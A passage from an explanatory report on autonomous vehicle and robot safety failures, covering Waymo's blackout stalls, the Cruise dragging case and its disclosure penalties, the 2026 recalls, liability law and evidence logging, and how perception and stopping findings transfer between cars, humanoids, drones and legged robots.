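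Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

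The city described the effect on its emergency services in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. Stalled robotaxis also blocked public transport at least seven times. Emergency dispatchers, already handling about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city says its records undercount these incidents, but also that it is hard to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut.

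Delays like these can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If each operator could answer one request a minute and 80 requests arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take nearly nine minutes to reach an operator, even though demand was only 14% above capacity.

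Stopped cars can also make the backlog harder to clear. Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. He also questions whether a car should pause in a live lane while it waits. In his view, it should either keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition.

Remote help may be unavailable in an emergency. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo blames the backlog for the delays.

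The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right but incomplete, because the cars' reliance on confirmation was a design choice, which Waymo has since changed. Its staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request help less often, and staff receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Both changes depend on knowing in advance what the cars will need help with. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might request help with many different kinds of debris, and a notice about traffic lights would not reduce those requests.

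## How do investigators decide who is responsible?

Several bodies can investigate the same accident for different purposes. Safety boards look for causes so they can recommend ways to prevent another accident. Vehicle regulators decide whether a product has a defect that its maker must fix. Police and workplace inspectors look for a person or company that broke a legal duty, while civil courts decide who has to pay.

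| Investigator | Question | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety board, such as the NTSB | What caused the accident? | Recommendations, with no ruling on liability |
| Vehicle regulator, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Does the vehicle have a safety defect? | A recall |
| Police or workplace inspectors | Did someone break a legal duty? | A prosecution or fine |
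| Civil court | Was someone negligent, or was the product defective? | Compensation |

Different bodies can assign responsibility for the same crash differently. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised both the operator and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the operator. No court ruled on the software because Uber settled.

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and they could also reach different conclusions. Suppose a badly parked van had hidden the child until the last moment. The NTSB might list the van first among the causes and recommend changes to school parking, while NHTSA could still find a defect if the car had passed the school faster than a careful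 driver would.

### The box-lifting robot in Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

The next day, Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the robot's sensor had recognised the man as a box. A day later, police gave a different account in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The head of investigations at the local police station described the robot as a simple machine, without advanced AI, that picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another officer, who spoke anonymously, said that this was "clearly not a case where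 a robot confused a human with a box" and that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had approached holding a box, which had probably triggered the machine.

Police were then considering both human error and technical defects. The outcome of their investigation does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they held the man, his employer, the plant or the robot's maker responsible.

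A machine can only confuse a person with a box if it can tell them apart, and nothing in the police account suggests that this one could. Its sensor was designed to detect boxes, and if the man was holding one, the sensor may have worked correctly. A classifier with a single label would be just as limited, because softmax would give that label a probability of 1 for any input.

Calling the accident "misrecognition" also wrongly suggests that the remedy was better software. A fence, a light barrier or a locked power switch could have protected anyone within reach of the arms, whatever they were carrying. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) described public concern that industrial robots give people working nearby a false sense of security. Headlines about a robot mistaking a man for a box may add to that false sense of security by implying that such machines can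 normally tell the difference.

### When investigators ask whether someone broke a duty

Workplace investigators can often decide a case without knowing what the machine detected. In May 2025, a conveyor belt in Japan killed a worker who was adjusting a machine attached to it. The Wakayama Labour Standards Inspection Office announced in *労働安全衛生法違反容疑で書類送検* (2025) that it had referred the employer, a stone-crushing company, and its factory manager to prosecutors. Inspectors suspected that the company had stopped the belt without taking steps to prevent a restart, such as locking the starting device or attaching a warning sign. The same question would apply even if the belt had been able to detect people reliably.

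The person under suspicion may also be a colleague. Asia Business Daily's *Colleague Charged for Causing Death of Coworker* describes a death at an electronics factory in Jangseong, South Korea, where a worker allegedly started a stopped machine without warning the people nearby, killing a cleaner. Police investigated the worker for professional negligence and looked into whether the factory had followed the rules on locks and warning signs.

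Investigators sometimes blame the person who died. After a conveyor belt killed a worker at Maeil Dairies, prosecutors in Pyeongtaek found insufficient evidence to charge the chief executive under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which can make executives criminally liable for workplace deaths. The prosecutors attributed the accident to the worker's negligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges*.

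That conclusion is harder to accept when the danger is well known. Asia Business Daily reported that industrial robots injured or killed 355 people in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, including 29 who died. In 53% of cases, the robot had caught or pinched the person, so an employer who sends someone to inspect a robot's arms should expect that the arms might move.

### How Cruise's penalties turned on disclosure

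On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out what happened next. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly inferred that something had hit the side of the car. The software therefore attempted a minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling over out of traffic, and the car dragged the woman about six metres (20 feet) at around 7 mph.

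The software had a category for people and had detected the woman before the impact, but afterwards it neither classified nor tracked her, although her legs were still visible to one of the car's cameras. It also misjudged the situation as a whole, since a driver who knew that someone was under the car would have kept it still. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

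The fines were for what Cruise told the authorities. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission. Press reports put its settlement with the woman at between $8 million and $12 million.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further and suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the car's initial stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the company's staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some of them from seeing it clearly. The staff had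 then failed to mention the dragging.

Punishing bad disclosure makes sense, because regulators can't require a company to fix a fault they don't know about. Yet if Cruise had fully described the dragging from the start, it might have faced a recall, a suspension and a claim for compensation, but none of these fines. And no court decided whether a reasonable company would have let a car pull over without first checking underneath it.

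The hazard affected Zoox as well as Cruise. In May 2025, Zoox recalled cars that might start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox said that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert remote staff.

### The 2026 recalls

In 2026, Zoox and Waymo issued recalls that news reports could easily describe as failures to recognise something. The first section separated missing categories from missed objects and misunderstood scenes, and the recalls include examples of more than one kind:

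| Recall | Behaviour | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, June | Entered freeway construction zones | Missed signs, misunderstood scenes or wrong priorities |
| Zoox, July | Drove into heavy smoke | A missing category, or poor detection of a known one |
| Waymo, November | Entered closed freeway lanes | Misunderstood scenes |
| Waymo, November | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Lost sight of a known object |

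The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars might enter construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

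The Phoenix cars probably missed or misread signs, which are standard objects for a car to recognise. The Bay Area cars drove between the cones, so they may well have detected them without working out that the lane was closed. If the cars gave too much weight to another hazard, the fault was in planning, and better recognition alone would not have fixed it.

The Zoox recall, which followed the robotaxi's drive into a smoke-covered fire scene in June, is the best candidate for a failure caused by a missing category. But Zoox gave conflicting accounts of the repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), it wrote that the update "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, which suggests that the software could already detect smoke but did so badly. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Zoox described the update as "adding the ability to detect and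 respond to heavy smoke", which suggests that the software couldn't detect it before. Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank, so the filing doesn't show which account is right. Waymo had also left that field blank in its filing on construction zones two weeks earlier.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November recalls each appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes. California had already banned Waymo from its freeways, calling repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

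In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across every lane to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls also being confused on first encountering a roadblock, but staying behind the police car out of common sense. The Waymo presumably had a category for other vehicles, but it also needed to recognize that the police car was closing the road.

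The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reported that the Waymo obeyed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The label set was clearly not the problem. A driver who briefly loses sight of a police officer usually assumes the last instruction still holds, and a robot needs a similar rule for people it can no longer detect.

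Recognizing a hazard can help little if the robot responds wrongly, as an earlier Waymo recall shows. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop.

### When a missing category counts as a defect

US vehicle safety law covers any defect in a vehicle's performance that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, not just manufacturing errors. A car can therefore be defective even if every part works as its designers intended, so many SOTIF failures can lead to a recall. In its filing, for example, Zoox estimated that 100% of the 105 affected cars had the defect.

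A recall also doesn't require anyone to prove negligence. Zoox's own safety committee decided to issue one 17 days after the smoke incident, in which the car was empty and nobody was hurt. Every affected car had new software eight days after that decision. A lawsuit takes much longer and compensates a victim rather than fixing the whole fleet.

Recalls are limited because they usually deal with one hazard at a time, after something has gone wrong. Software that can now detect smoke may be no better at handling a fallen power line or a loose horse. Hogan expects robotaxis to learn the social side of driving "recall by recall". That is a bad way to find out about hazards that kill people the first time, though it may be tolerable when a car blocks a junction.

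Besides improving recognition and priorities, Waymo's June repair made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This could help in zones that the software never identifies with confidence, but the car will not slow down if it has no evidence of a construction zone.

The repair didn't solve the problem either. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, it recorded 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, Rivers reports. We can't tell whether the update reduced the risk without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. In November, Waymo stopped driving on freeways altogether as an interim remedy.

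NHTSA is investigating whether another repair failed. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo mentioned features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so the cars may have been following a rule that is sensible in other situations. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal.

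Regulators can also demand several repairs at once. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that Morrison wanted the problems fixed by the end of the month, including failures to recognise smoke and flares. The demand covered several related hazards and applied to companies that had not yet had an accident with smoke, but it still started from a list of hazards.

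A company can't avoid defects just by making its cars brake more readily, because a false stop can be a defect too. In May 2024, NHTSA began to examine reports that Zoox cars had braked unexpectedly and that other vehicles had then hit them from behind. NHTSA's *Investigation* summary says the agency closed the inquiry after Zoox issued a recall. A company therefore has to show that its cars handle both false stops and missed stops reasonably well.

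### Who holds the evidence?

To determine whether the software missed an object or detected it but had no category for it, an investigator needs to know which labels the software could assign and which it did assign. Without Uber's data, the NTSB could have learned from video that the Tempe car failed to brake, but not that the software had repeatedly relabelled Herzberg.

The law does not generally require companies to keep the labels that a robot's software gave to surrounding objects. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires the vehicles to record events such as emergency braking, detected collisions and minimal risk manoeuvres, but not these labels.

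Neither UN Regulation 157 nor UN Regulation 160 requires a history of object labels. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre, along with the time and, where appropriate, the reason. This helps to establish whether the person or the system was driving. Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, which store measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash.

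If the Tempe car had kept only a log of this kind, the log could have shown that the system was on, that Vasquez took the wheel and that the car then hit something. Because she took the wheel an instant before impact, the log might even have recorded that the operator was driving at the moment of the collision. It would not have recorded the label changes, the discarded tracking history or the assumption that "other" objects stand still.

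Investigators depend on the company's own logs, and often on the company to say which incidents exist. In its inquiry into school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo about further incidents in which Waymo was "aware of an allegation" of the behaviour. Zoox told NHTSA that the smoke incident was the only one of its kind, after reviewing similar events itself. Zoox's statement may be accurate, but a car that failed to detect smoke might not have recorded any. To find such cases, someone would have to search the raw sensor data, which companies may not keep for uneventful trips.

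Outside evidence such as security footage can help. In Goseong, it gave police their first reason to doubt that the robot had mistaken a man for a box. But footage shows only what a machine did, and several software faults can produce the same movement.

A better rule would require the vehicle to save its object list, with labels, probabilities, positions and predicted paths, covering perhaps the 30 seconds before any collision or emergency manoeuvre. A car that tracked 50 objects ten times a second, using 200 bytes for each, would need 3 megabytes, about as much as a photograph. The list would omit objects that the software never detected, so investigators would also need some raw camera or lidar data. The raw data takes far more space and raises privacy problems, because it records everyone nearby.

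### The legal tests

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is worth taking if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

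Suppose slowing down near unidentified objects would cost a robotaxi company $2 million a year in delays but prevent a crash that has a 30% chance of happening each year and would do $10 million of harm. The expected benefit is $3 million a year, so the company should slow its cars. If the chance were 10%, the benefit would be $1 million, and omitting the precaution would not be negligent under the formula. This is the same comparison as in the earlier rule for when to stop, applied to a whole design instead of a single object. It is just as sensitive to guesses about rare events, and juries seldom calculate it.

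In a product liability case, the court looks at the product rather than at how careful the company was. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In Tempe, an obvious alternative was to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, which Uber did within nine months of the crash. But federal rules of evidence generally bar a claimant from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. The claimant would need other evidence that the alternative was available, such as testimony from engineers.

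The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the claimant does not have to prove negligence. A product is not defective just because a better version exists, such as one with a longer label set.

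Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This would help an injured person obtain label histories that the company had kept, but it would help less if the company had never recorded the data.

A company can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This "state of the art" defence seems unlikely to succeed when the defect is an incomplete label set. Hendrycks and Gimpel described classifiers' confident answers to unfamiliar images in 2016, and "Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions" described the same problem in object detectors a year later. A company cannot use the defence merely because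 nobody has found a complete solution, since the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. National governments can exclude the defence for some products.

A software company that still controls a product's updates after selling it can be liable for failing to supply one that the product needs to stay safe. A robotaxi company that learned about the problem with smoke from a competitor's recall and did nothing would have a weak defense.

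### Is an incomplete label set foreseeable?

A collision with an unrecognized object is arguably foreseeable if the developer gave the software an "other" class, because that class exists for objects that fit none of the named ones. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held that the explosion did not have to be foreseeable, because burns from a lamp were. By the same reasoning, a company does not have to predict that its car will meet a mattress, only that it will meet something it has no label for and might hit it.

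Many objects that robots have no category for are ordinary. Fires happen in every city, and police officers direct traffic after concerts. It would be odd to call smoke unforeseeable just because a developer left it off the list of categories.

Defendants can reply that every manufacturer knows its product will eventually fail in some way, so if "something unexpected" counts as a foreseeable hazard, the foreseeability test excludes nothing. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about threw the liquid out and burned a man. A splash was foreseeable, but the English Court of Appeal held that an eruption was a different kind of accident, and the employer was not liable. A robotaxi company could make the same argument if an object caused a new kind of accident, perhaps by wrapping around a wheel and pulling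 down a pole.

The company could also admit that the gap was foreseeable but argue that nobody could reasonably have closed it. Even the detector that Ilyas and colleagues trained on unusual street objects missed many of them, and stopping for every doubtful object would cause rear-end crashes and block ambulances. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A court that made the cars much more cautious might therefore keep people in more dangerous ones. But a good safety record does not excuse a mistake that the company could easily have prevented, just as a surgeon's record does not excuse leaving a sponge in a patient.

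The claimants have the better argument on foreseeability, because developers have known for years that their lists are incomplete. The defendants have the stronger argument about what they could have done, and it will often decide the case. Claimants do better to focus on what the software did after detecting something it couldn't identify, because the company chose that behaviour in advance. If they argue only that the label set should have included mattresses, the defendants can reply that no list is complete. Uber could not have listed everything that might cross Mill Avenue, but it could have chosen not to treat everything in the "other" class as stationary.

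## How far do findings from one kind of robot hold for another?

The causes of these failures carry over between kinds of robot much better than the remedies do. Any robot that bases its behaviour on a label can go wrong when the label is wrong, whether it drives, walks or flies. But a detector trained on data from a car can lose more than half its score on a four-legged robot, and stopping, which makes a warehouse truck safe, can make a humanoid fall over.

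### Six differences that matter

A finding from one robot is more likely to hold for another if the two have similar speeds, surroundings, sensors and people nearby, and if both can safely stand still. The consequences of a false stop also matter, because they determine how readily a robot should react.

| Robot | Speed and stopping distance | Is standing still safe? | Surroundings | Who may be nearby | Common sensors | Cost of a false stop |
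|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 m/s, 35 m | Often not | Open roads | Anyone | Cameras, lidar, radar | Rear-end crash, blocked ambulance |
| Factory arm | Varies with load and reach | Usually | Closed cell | Trained workers | Light barriers, laser scanners | Lost production |
| Warehouse vehicle | 1.5 m/s, 1.2 m | Usually | Controlled building | Mostly workers | Laser scanners | Delay, blocked aisle |
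| Delivery robot | 1.7 m/s, 1.5 m | On a pavement, but not on a crossing | Open pavements | Anyone | Cameras, radar, ultrasound | Blocked pavement |
| Delivery drone | 33 m/s, 145 m | No, it has to hover or land | Open air, cluttered near the ground | Anyone underneath | Cameras, altitude sensors | Landing in a bad place |
| Lawn mower | 0.5 m/s, 0.2 m | Yes, once the blades stop | Gardens | Children, pets, wildlife | Bump sensors, sometimes cameras | Uncut grass |
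| Humanoid | 1 m/s, about 1 m | Only while it can balance | Mostly factories so far | Mostly workers | Cameras, lidar | A fall, or a dropped load |

The speeds are typical values, except the drone's, which is the top cruising speed of Amazon's delivery drone. Most of the distances allow 0.3 seconds to react and no safety margin. The drone's distance also assumes that it can slow at 4 m/s².

A warehouse vehicle and a delivery robot need almost the same distance to stop, so the same braking calculations apply to both. But many protective fields are designed on the assumption that a person in the way will notice the machine and stand still. That is reasonable for trained warehouse workers, but it doesn't carry over to delivery robots, which may meet a toddler on the pavement.

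Experts from several industries reached a similar conclusion at a 2024 seminar. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report that simpler safety functions that don't use AI can limit the risks of AI in a controlled place such as a factory, but are unlikely to adapt easily to more open environments.

### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

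Cutting the power is a standard way to make a machine safe. A factory arm or a warehouse truck comes to rest and stays there without energy or software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking humanoid would fall if its power were cut. Its safe state is standing upright, which it can do only while its balancing software keeps working.

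Stopping too sharply can knock a two-legged robot over. It can halt quickly with both feet on the floor, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light barrier across the open side. When someone crosses the barrier, a safety controller wirelessly commands the robot to stop and stand. The worst-case response takes about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1 second for the robot itself to halt. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the workspace's shorter side.

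The researchers also cut the wireless link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 12 trials without falling. An emergency stop that cuts the power can have a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody can calculate such a rate for this humanoid yet, because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails.

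At some moments, a humanoid may have no safe way to stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated a G1 that picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They simulated stops from moments throughout the task, and about 28% ended in a fall or a collision. In a typical failure, the robot's legs were still but its arms hit something as they moved into the stopping pose, because the stopping program took no account of the surroundings. The arms could also hit an unmodelled object next to the robot.

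Sun and colleagues then trained a network to predict whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop before it reached a dangerous moment. In simulation, one setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe moments but flagged 38% of the safe ones. On a real robot, the network caught 94% of the unsafe moments and flagged 30% of the safe ones.

When the researchers increased the floor's friction in simulation, the share of unsafe moments the network caught fell from 89% to 75%, because the robot tripped in ways the training had not covered. So even a finding about one robot doing one task may not hold on a different floor.

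Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe moments meets the requirements of SIL 2, a reliability grade for industrial safety functions. This seems too optimistic, because the figure comes from simulation and the real robot fell short of it. Ding and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say more cautiously that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but cannot by itself provide the failure rates that certification requires.

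The International Organization for Standardization is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers humanoids and four-legged robots, but only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

### Drones have to find somewhere to land

A drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors, and hovering drains its battery, so it eventually has to land. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone makes a "safe contingent landing" when it encounters unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear spot.

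The fallback therefore relies on the perception system that may have caused the problem. A car that cannot identify an object can brake without identifying anything else, but a drone has to check that the ground below is clear of washing lines, trampolines and children before landing. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while taking off from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. It landed without injuring anyone, but a drone in that situation might hit another cable as it descends.

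People below a drone may also need a warning to get out of the way. In Switzerland, a Matternet delivery drone crashed about 50 metres from a group of kindergarten children. Neither the children nor their two teachers heard a warning signal, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report SUI-9903*.

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day. They made the morning scan at about 6:58, workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The factual report does not cover what the drones' own sensors detected.

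AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon said it was confident there "wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology. According to DroneDJ, Amazon then added visual inspections for "moving obstructions such as cranes".

If the drones relied on the morning scan to avoid tall obstacles, Amazon's statement may be true in the same narrow sense that Uber's software worked as designed in Tempe. A list of known obstacles has the same weakness as a list of known categories, and the list from the scan was out of date within about an hour. Looking out for cranes will help the drones avoid them, but the drones would still need a way to avoid any tall obstacle that goes up between inspections.

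### A robot that walks on without vision

Some legged robots can keep walking when their cameras fail. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that stops using its camera when the images become unreliable. It then walks using measurements of its joints and its body's movement.

The researchers trained it in two stages:

1. A "teacher" program learned to walk in simulation with an accurate map of the terrain. On ordinary ground such as slopes and stairs, the researchers hid the map 40% of the time, so that the program also learned to walk without it.
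2. A "student" program learned to copy the teacher using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view. The researchers corrupted the images in bursts of 0.1 to 5 seconds. During each burst, the student learned to copy what the teacher would do without a map, and to close a "gate" that shuts out the camera.

The gate uses a reliability score between 0 and 1. It closes if the score drops below 0.5 and reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. Without this gap, the gate would flip back and forth whenever the score hovered around the threshold, which is the same problem as an object's label flickering.

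Wang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions in simulation, using strongly corrupted images. Each figure is the share of 100 runs in which the robot crossed the terrain:

| Terrain | Teacher always had the map | No gate | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
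| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from practising without the map. The gate helped further, especially on slopes and stairs. This suggests that a fallback needs its own training, because a robot trained only with good images hasn't learned to walk without them.

The gate missed 3% of images with the kinds of corruption researchers had used to train it, but 24% of images with stripes or patches that resembled reflections, which were not in its training data. It mistakenly closed on only about 0.3% to 0.4% of good images.

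The researchers tested a real Unitree Go2 under six kinds of interference, including a covered camera, a bright torch and a waving mirror. The robot succeeded in all 90 trials on flat ground and in 83 of 90 on stairs. Five of the seven failures involved motion blur, which was not one of the three kinds of corruption used in training.

These are good results, but the tests used damaged images, not clear images of unmodelled objects, so they do not show how the robot would handle one. If a mattress made the gate close, the robot could walk into it. The fallback also works only on ground that the robot can cross by feel, so it wouldn't help a robot that was about to jump a gap.

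### Detectors on a different robot

A detector's score depends partly on the robot that carries the sensor. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test of 18 detectors that find vehicles and pedestrians in lidar data. The researchers trained all of them on data from a car, then tested them on data from a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. Three of the detectors show the pattern, with average precision as the measure:

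| Detector | Car | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN++ | 57.0% | 40.1% | 22.4% |
| PV-RCNN | 56.6% | 39.7% | 22.9% |
| IA-SSD | 34.9% | 35.8% | 24.9% |

The ranking changed as well as the scores. PV-RCNN++ was the best of the 18 detectors on the car but only sixth on the four-legged robot. IA-SSD was third from last on the car but best on the four-legged robot. Someone choosing a detector for a legged robot from tests on cars could therefore pick the wrong one.

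The paper attributes the drop to how the robots move and where their sensors are mounted. A car tilts by less than 5 degrees, while drones and four-legged robots can tilt by up to 20. A drone also sees objects from above, and a four-legged robot sees them from below. The robots may also have collected their data in different places, so differences in their bodies may not explain the whole drop.

Adapting a model to the new robot can recover much of the loss. In a separate comparison on the four-legged robot, PV-RCNN scored 27% after training on car data and 44% after it was then adapted with unlabelled scans from the four-legged robot. Training it on labelled scans from that robot gave a slightly lower score, 40%. Adaptation still requires a developer to collect data on the new robot.

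A detector's scores can also drop when it is moved from one car to another. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one driving dataset did much worse on another recorded with a different lidar sensor. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) states that training a separate model for each sensor arrangement is acceptable for many robots that work in fixed places. Separate models suit a factory better than a company whose fleet includes several generations of vehicle.

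Information about occupied space may carry over better than labels do. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, trained a network both to label each lidar point and to predict which space is occupied. In some of their tests, adding the prediction task improved the network's labels on sensors not used in training.

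All these tests used known categories. They probably understate the difficulty of handling unmodelled objects, since a detector that struggles to recognise a car from a new angle may treat ordinary cars as unknown.

### Alarm thresholds need resetting

An alarm threshold is even harder to reuse than a detector. Suppose the unfamiliarity scores of ordinary objects follow a bell curve, and engineers set the threshold so that 5% of these objects raise an alarm. If they then move the system to a robot that shakes more, and the shaking raises every score by one standard deviation, 26% of ordinary objects will raise an alarm.

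The AUROC would not reveal this problem. If the scores of unknown and ordinary objects rise by the same amount, the system still ranks unknown objects above ordinary ones as reliably as before, and only the threshold is wrong.

In some tests of robot monitors, too, methods ranked cases well but did much worse at fixed thresholds. These monitors detect faults or unusual conditions, not unmodelled objects, but they also raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes a simple method whose AUROC was often above 90%, but whose results at fixed thresholds were much lower and very inconsistent. The paper's own, more elaborate method was steadier but did worse on data from mobile robots.

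A change of surroundings can also trigger false alarms on the same robot. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) warns that its fault detector may raise one when a robot drives onto different terrain. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a program for controlling robot arms, calls its threshold "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee". It is sensible to treat any threshold this way, and the rule needs to be applied again on each new robot.

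A humanoid may need a different kind of score. *RAPT* (2026) reports a monitor for the G1 humanoid that caught 56 of 63 faulty runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Its developers found that a fault often affects only a few of the robot's many measurements, so a single overall score can hide it.

### What hedgehogs revealed about lawn mower tests

A safety test can leave out something the robot will meet, such as a hedgehog in the case of robotic lawn mowers. The European safety standard for these mowers includes tests with probes that represent human feet, but a hedgehog is much lower than a leg and may curl up instead of running away.

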